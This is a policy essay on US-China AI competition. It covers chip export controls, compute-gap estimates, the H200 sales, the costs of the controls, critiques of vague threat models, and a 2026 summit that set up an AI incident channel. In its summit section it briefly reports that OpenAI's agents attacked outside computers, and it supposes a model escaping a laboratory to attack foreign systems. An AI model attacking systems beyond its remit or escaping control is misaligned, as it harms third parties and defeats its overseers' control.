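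OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion people. Serving China's 1.4 billion people at the same level would take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or more than 40% of China's total computing power. If controls halved that total, the same service would take about 85% of what remained, and Chinese companies would have to choose between running today's models and training better ones.

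A cap on compute therefore addresses harms that depend on having the best models or running very many copies. The clearest is a Chinese lead in AI, especially if it comes from millions of AI copies doing research at once. A cap may also hold back the civilian models that hackers download and PLA headquarters adapt, although GLM-5.3 showed that a laboratory can greatly improve a model's hacking with modest further training. A compute shortage would also limit police who wanted an AI agent to investigate every citizen for hours.

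### The compute gap

In December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group estimated how much American policy could change the compute totals. They divided the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips those companies rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through the largest American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. That widens the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

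| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If total American compute is the same in both scenarios, robust enforcement would leave China with about 42% less compute in 2027 than the transactional approach would. In 2030, China would have 71% less if its chipmaking grows slowly and 40% less if it grows fast. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has never managed to do. Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent policy between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing.

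ChinaTalk's count roughly agrees with Rhodium's second scenario. Rented and smuggled chips make up 52% of ChinaTalk's total, so losing all of them would about double the gap. But enforcement can't recover the smuggled chips already in Chinese data centres. It can only stop more from arriving while the existing ones wear out or become obsolete.

Other estimates of today's gap range from about 6 to 14 times, largely because they count different things.

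- ChinaTalk compares its 2.8 million with a world total of 20 million. If Americans could use everything else, they would have about six times as much as China.
- The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage at roughly seven times, and Parrack at nine.
- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%, a ratio of about 14. That leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

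Smuggling is a large part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew about 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would mean around 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times ChinaTalk's central figure.

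For a harm that needs a fixed amount of compute, a smaller supply works as a delay. If China's compute doubles every *T* months, removing a fraction *c* of it postpones the day when China reaches any given amount by

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*)).

The 42% cut in 2027 would cause a delay of about nine months if compute doubles every year, and under five months if it doubles every six months, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. Better training methods shorten the delay further because they reduce the compute needed. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and GLM-5.3 was about five months behind. If compute were all that mattered, robust enforcement would bring the lag to between ten and fourteen months, and only the upper end of that falls within Anthropic's range.

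### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. It is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but far better than the H20, which the administration had restricted eight months earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out in January with the rule that moved such chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. An exporter has to show that its sales to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount of the same product that US customers have received, and that they will not delay American orders. A US laboratory has to test the chips. The buyer cannot be a military user and has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

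Whether allowing H200 sales to China makes sense depends on which harm US policy is meant to prevent. Someone who worries only about the PLA's own laboratories could accept the sales, since those laboratories can get a few thousand chips either way. Nvidia's argument for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips supports the sales, as does concern for American exports.

Someone who fears a decisive Chinese lead would refuse to sell China the H200, because the chip adds computing power, the one input required in bulk for such a lead. Anthropic warns of an authoritarian triumph "on the back of American compute". People who worry about the PLA adapting civilian models, or about the next GLM, also have reason to refuse, since the likely buyers include the companies that train those models.

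Officials mostly talked about the benefits of selling. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* records. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither statement explains why the military uses that BIS listed in 2022 were no longer a reason to refuse export licenses.

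The rule's preamble comes closer to a threat model. It describes the conditions as a way to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. That is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", since it could be met even if China had 90% as much compute as the United States.

The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on where the chips will go. ByteDance can get a case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing, but BIS still applies a presumption of denial if the company wants them for a data centre in Malaysia, where Americans could more easily find out how it was using them. The rule covers only chips that pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. Revenue seems to explain this arrangement better than any danger does.

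Some officials apparently disagreed about the sales. The Information reported that Kessler pushed staff to approve exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's licensed chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had been limiting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. ChinaTalk estimates that letting them in would raise China's compute by about a fifth, more than the compute from all the smuggled chips it counted. Several Chinese internet companies had already obtained around 10,000 H200s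 each, nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

In December 2025, days after Trump announced the sales, his adviser David Sacks complained that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outsmarting American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The complaint makes sense if the strategy was to keep China dependent on American chips. An official trying to limit China's compute would have welcomed the rejection.

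Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would set a firmer limit on better chips, keeping Blackwells out of China for at least 18 months.

### What the controls cost

The most visible cost is lost sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the licence requirement of April 2025 left it with H20 chips it could not sell, and it expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Those losses are a poor guide to the cost today. CNAS (2026) calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing, with demand exceeding what factories can make, so Nvidia can sell in the United States most of what it is barred from selling in China. The cost would rise again if factories caught up with demand, or if Nvidia had already made chips that only Chinese customers wanted.

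Faster Chinese self-reliance could be a bigger drawback of the controls, and the evidence is divided. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after restrictions on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's exports. The controls had clearly given Huawei customers. Rhodium Group noted at the time that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had reportedly raised the share of its AI chips that were usable from 20% to 40% by early 2025.

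Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, it estimates that the chips' total computing power would be 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The main reason is that controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC from making more advanced chips. Export controls therefore seem to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips while making those chips worse and scarcer.

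It is also unclear how much US controls drive China's push to make its own chips. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first big controls, and in 2026 it held back H200 chips that the US was willing to sell. Even ending the controls completely might not have kept China dependent on US chips.

The value of enforcement depends on when the harm would come. By Rhodium's figures, enforcement makes a large difference in 2027 whatever Huawei does. If Chinese chipmaking grows fast, though, the gap would fall to 5 times by 2030 even with robust enforcement. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in the next year or two can reasonably accept faster Chinese self-reliance in exchange for a larger gap now. But if the competition will last decades, as Ding's theory suggests, what Huawei will be making in 2035 is the greater concern.

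Controls also depend on other governments, which do not always share the American view of the danger. By early 2025 the Netherlands and Japan had restricted spare parts and upgrades for chipmaking machines, but still let their companies' engineers service machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if their engineers left, Chinese engineers would take over and foreigners would no longer see what the factories were doing. Under the MATCH Act, another bill that McGuire expects to pass soon, Congress would ban the Dutch company ASML from exporting a whole class of machines to China.

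The AI Diffusion Rule had caused similar trouble before it took effect, because its 18 favoured countries included only some European Union members, which split the Union's single market. The remote-access rule has shifted some of the burden to Southeast Asia. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries there, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. Some customers with no link to China will presumably also wait longer for their servers.

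*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the large democracies and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and China as dominant in critical raw materials. Rhodium Group's summary of the study concludes that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. If that is right, an export control that annoys the Dutch or Malaysian government does the United States more harm than blocking the sale does it good.

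China can also retaliate. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms on it. Ten days later, China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, which are used in many motors and guided weapons. The two governments suspended both rules for a year in November. Tariffs had already strained relations, so the Entity List rule was probably not the only cause. But an American control that leads to a shortage of magnets for missiles can harm the forces it is meant to protect.

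### Matching the seven measures

In the table below, a measure is a direct fit if it acts on something that is needed to cause the harm and hard to replace. It is a partial fit if it only delays the harm, or if the attacker has a substitute that is nearly as good. The grades assume the government enforces each measure well, and they ignore its drawbacks.

The three measures that limit compute do nothing about American dependence on Chinese models, because open-weight models do not need Chinese chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. The Entity List is a good way to avoid complicity, which only requires refusing to sell, but a weaker way to disarm a laboratory that needs sixteen chips and can buy them through a middleman.

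| Measure | Direct fit | Partial fit | No fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | A Chinese lead in frontier training and mass use of AI | Future Chinese models that hack or advise commanders; police use of AI agents on a huge scale | Small military models; today's camera networks; models already published |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | The same lead, over several years | The same future models, but later | Anything China can do with the chips it has |
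| Limits on remote access | Training of frontier models on rented chips | A Chinese lead, since most of China's compute is at home | Projects that need only a few hundred chips |
| Entity List | American complicity in repression and weapons work | Weapons design by listed laboratories | Published models; data sent to Chinese apps |
| Action against distillation | American developers' losses from copying | A Chinese lead; Chinese models that hack | Targeting; surveillance; data sent to Chinese apps |
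| Restrictions on Chinese models at home | Data sent to Chinese apps; hidden flaws in government and critical systems | Dependence; slanted answers | The PLA, Chinese police and hackers abroad |
| Controls on exporting American models | Hackers' use of an American model that has no equal elsewhere | Distillation; a Chinese lead | Attacks with Chinese models; today's camera networks |

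## Why the threat is often stated vaguely, and whether that is a fault

Protecting the American lead in AI is such a loose goal that it could justify almost any measure. Supporters and opponents of selling the H200 to China could both cite it. Some critics think officials and companies describe the Chinese threat vaguely because vagueness is useful to them. The usual reply is that the danger is broad and has to be described that way.

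### The critics

Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on Chinese technology, makes the charge most directly. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he writes that researchers first proposed controlling AI through its chips because they feared misuse in general. In 2021 and 2022, attention in Washington shifted to the possibility that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". Triolo thinks officials never properly weighed that possibility against the costs of the controls, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars for chip companies and their suppliers. He also accuses them of ignoring the benefits advanced AI could bring to health care and green technology, in China and elsewhere.

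Triolo argued in mid-2025 that the companies building China's best models had little or no connection to its armed forces. That is harder to believe now, given the PLA's tenders for DeepSeek and Qwen and the Cyberspace Force's reported visits to Zhipu. But the complaint about unspecified advantages is still valid, because evidence that the PLA is a customer doesn't show what China would gain by being first.

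Alvin Wang Graylin, who has written with Triolo, objects to the idea of a single race. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* quoted his view that American strategy may be "over-concentrated on a single dimension of competition". Bauschard makes a similar point by asking what exactly China would lead in.

Others ask who benefits from talk of a race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, examined this in 2023. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from spring 2026, updates the history. It draws on a forthcoming paper whose co-authors include Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He calls the race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because people who believe in it may bring it about.

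The Chinese government says the real aim of US policy is containment. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Chinese ministries regularly complain that Washington "overstretches" the concept of national security to cover ordinary trade. On this view, American officials are vague because it would sound ugly to say that their true purpose is to keep China weaker and poorer.

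Sullivan denied this in April 2023, calling the controls "tailored measures" and not a technology blockade. But Gina Raimondo had said in 2021 that the United States needed to work with Europe if it wanted to "slow down China's innovation rate", which is much closer to Beijing's account. Beijing is badly placed to complain about broad definitions, though, because its own 2015 national security law extends to the economy, culture and outer space.

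### What companies gain

The commercial explanation has the most evidence. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to split up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Three years later a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that bills to increase competition among technology companies endangered national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then made a similar argument in a letter. The AI Now Institute notes that *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

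Companies have since used the same argument against AI safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how risky their use was, so the website may have had little effect on the veto.

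OpenAI has also cited China when asking the government for money and policy changes. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. OpenAI's reply to the Trump administration's request for comments on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

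The companies' positions on chip controls also suit their businesses. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, has Chinese competitors that need chips, while Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Few companies, if any, seem to have cited the race as a reason for Washington to adopt a policy that would hurt their own business. Anthropic comes closest, since Amodei's proposed speed limits would also slow his own company.

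None of this shows that the danger is imaginary, since companies can profit from fear of a real danger. Companies also don't always get what they want. The Biden administration imposed the 2022 controls although they cost Nvidia sales, and in 2021 it had explicitly rejected the idea that America needs domestic monopolies to compete with foreign ones. Commercial motives better explain why the race argument is so common than why civil servants at BIS leave out the final harm.

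The critics have interests too. The AI Now Institute wants stricter regulation of technology companies, and its case would be easier to make if the Chinese threat were mostly a product of lobbying. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also gave money to CSET and RAND, two research organisations that Transformer's article describes as shaping the Biden administration's policy. The article discloses this, and its criticism of a network that its own funder supported is, if anything, more credible as a result.

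### Coalitions, secrets and numbers

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. A slogan can unite people who would disagree about the details. For example, a campaigner for Uyghur rights, an admiral worried about Taiwan and an investor in OpenAI can all support staying ahead of China, but two of them might lose interest in a bill that named only one harm.

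Vagueness about the threat isn't always a fault. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on the reason for it. Legislatures could pass very little without them. But when circumstances change, the members of such a coalition have no shared reason to guide them. Under Biden, many officials wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Both administrations described AI as a race, but Trump's used the race to justify selling chips that Biden's had withheld.

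The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial, since nobody has published a draft from which officials deleted the mention of a harm to keep an ally's support.

Secrecy is a simpler explanation for the vagueness. The House committees' classified annex presumably contains evidence that would strengthen their case, and an official who can't mention an intercepted message may fall back on "national security". Secrecy explains missing evidence well, but it is a weaker explanation for why a statement doesn't say who would be harmed or when, because an official can say that the government fears a week-long blackout without revealing how it learned of the threat.

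Finally, a lead in AI is easier to measure than a harm. Analysts can count chips, compare test scores and estimate how many months separate two models. Estimating how many more ships a military could sink by using those chips would take a wargame and a good deal of guesswork. So nearly all the published numbers are about the lead, and officials who want to sound precise use those numbers.

A country's lead can be hard to measure even in missiles, whose purpose is clearer than that of AI. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had helped to convince American intelligence agencies that the United States was ahead.

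### The case for a broad threat model

The most common defence of stating the threat vaguely is that AI is a general-purpose technology whose uses nobody can list in advance. In 1952, for example, Bell Labs taught about forty companies, some of them foreign, to make transistors. An official asked that year to list the military consequences could not have foreseen satellite-guided bombs, and a policy that restricted only the listed uses would have missed most of the important ones.

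This is a good reason to end a list of harms with "among others", but not to omit the list. A technology with unforeseeable harms also has unforeseeable benefits. The transistor went into hearing aids and cheap radios as well, and it helped make Japan a rich ally. If unknown harms count in favour of a restriction, unknown benefits have to count against it, and the argument gives no way to tell which are larger. Like Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, it would justify withholding almost anything useful.

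Supporters of the controls also warn, as with the PLA's tenders, that a government which waits for proof will act too late. They are right, and an expected loss can justify expensive precautions even when the harm is unlikely. But a government can specify a harm before it happens. Western governments could say exactly what they feared when they stopped the *BBC China*, even though nobody had bombed a city with Libyan uranium.

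If no harm is named, the fear of acting too late supports almost any policy, including opposite ones. Triolo, for example, shares the fear that an American lead could provoke China to move against Taiwan. Such a move could not be undone either, so the same reasoning could support lifting the controls. Choosing between these policies requires comparing the two dangers, which means spelling out how each would come about and giving each at least a rough probability.

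The argument for secrecy is stronger for sources and weaknesses than for other details, because publishing them can do real harm. If the Pentagon published which of its submarines the PLA was closest to finding, the PLA would know where to direct its money. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied have vanished from the internet. Nobody outside China knows why, but a plausible explanation is that Chinese officials noticed who was reading them.

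Publishing what a policy is meant to achieve is much less risky than publishing the secret evidence behind it. China learns little of military value from a statement that the controls are meant to delay a certain kind of hacking model by a year. Governments can also show the secret evidence to legislators with clearances, but that works only if the legislators read it. Before the Senate voted on war with Iraq in 2002, only a handful of senators reportedly read the full intelligence estimate, which recorded the Energy Department's doubts about the aluminium tubes. If a government could justify a policy just by saying that its reasons are secret, it could justify any policy, and no outsider could object.

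The last and best defence is that broad rules are easier to enforce. The remote-access rule, for example, depends on where a parent company has its headquarters. A narrow rule against military use is easier to evade by lying than a broad rule against Chinese companies. Speed limits similarly stop some drivers who could safely go faster, because the police can measure speed but not skill.

Even a broad rule needs a precise purpose, because whether it is better than a narrow one can depend on how much harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose 1,000 Chinese companies want to rent chips. Twenty of them would each do $100 million of harm, and each of the others would bring the United States and its partners $1 million in benefits. A narrow rule that blocks half of the dangerous companies and none of the harmless ones is worth $1 billion. A broad rule that blocks every company prevents $2 billion of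 harm but gives up $980 million in benefits, so it is worth slightly more, at $1.02 billion. But if each dangerous company would do only $90 million of harm, the narrow rule is worth more, at $900 million compared with $820 million for the broad one.

The numbers are invented, and someone who fears a lost war would put the harm far higher. The choice between the two rules still depends on the size of the harm, which a vague account leaves out. Unlike the other defences, this one doesn't support every policy, because it rests on a claim that people can check. For example, if auditors could reliably see what rented chips were being used for, the case for the broad rule would weaken.

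### What vagueness costs

Sullivan's aim had no stopping point, and this soon showed in practice. In December 2023 Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around her limits and it still enabled Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". This makes sense as a way to close loopholes, but the next restriction then depends on what Nvidia makes rather than on what China could do with it. An administration that wants to relax the controls, as the current one did with the H200, also has no stated harm by which to judge when it has gone too far.

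The vagueness also means that nobody can say whether the policy is working. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks took it as proof that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Amodei argued that it made chip controls more important. Triolo has cited DeepSeek's models as evidence that Chinese companies could build advanced AI despite the controls. Each reading was possible because nobody had said beforehand what would count as success. If officials had promised in 2022 to keep Chinese models a year behind at hacking, GLM-5.3 would have shown that they had failed, and they could have tried something else.

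Vagueness also makes it harder to bargain. When Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme in December 2003, two months after the seizure of the *BBC China*, both sides could write down what Libya had to do. Inspectors removed the equipment, and the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions the next year, though other governments may have been put off such deals in 2011, when rebels killed Gaddafi after months of NATO bombing. If the American complaint is that China might take the lead in AI, China can only offer to stay behind, and no Chinese leader will offer that. China could respond to more specific complaints, for example by offering to hold back the weights of a model that hacks too well or to keep its hackers out of water systems.

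### The September summit

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI, the first under Trump, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

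Xi's state visit followed a few days later, and both governments announced the result in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House had said that the two sides agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

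The names differ mostly because of Trump's taste. The larger problem is that neither announcement defines "incident". Berkowitz points out that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments were still developing the channel and had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

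This leaves open whether Washington should have called Beijing when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers in the summer of 2026, or only if some of the computers were Chinese. It also leaves open whether someone's use of DeepSeek's model to steal customer data from South Korean banks counts as an incident involving a Chinese model or just a crime. If each government decides for itself what threatens national security, each will be tempted to keep quiet about its own embarrassing incidents.

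Washington and Moscow faced the same question with nuclear weapons. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it too began with little agreement on when to use it. In 1971 they agreed on what to report, including any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and any planned missile test that would fly beyond the country's borders towards the other, so an officer could tell from the agreement whether to call. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. The two countries did agree in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

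The summit is partly evidence against the critics. Triolo had predicted that the American approach would continue to block progress on AI safety, yet the two governments reached this agreement with the chip controls still in place. Vague wording may have helped, since neither side had to admit which of its own models might go wrong. On the other hand, Transformer quotes Sacks's account of a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is one anecdote, but it describes a drawback that no American agency seems to consider.

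Each side has also attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent says China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China, which had just signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. Each side can believe the other is negotiating from weakness because "ahead" has no agreed meaning. This ambiguity hardly matters for the hotline, which would be useful to either country whether it was ahead or behind.

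Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. The negotiators could start with one case that both governments have reason to fear, in which a model escapes from a laboratory in one country and attacks computers in the other. Each government could promise to call the other within a day and share the model's name and the addresses of the machines it is using, without having to say which country is ahead in AI.
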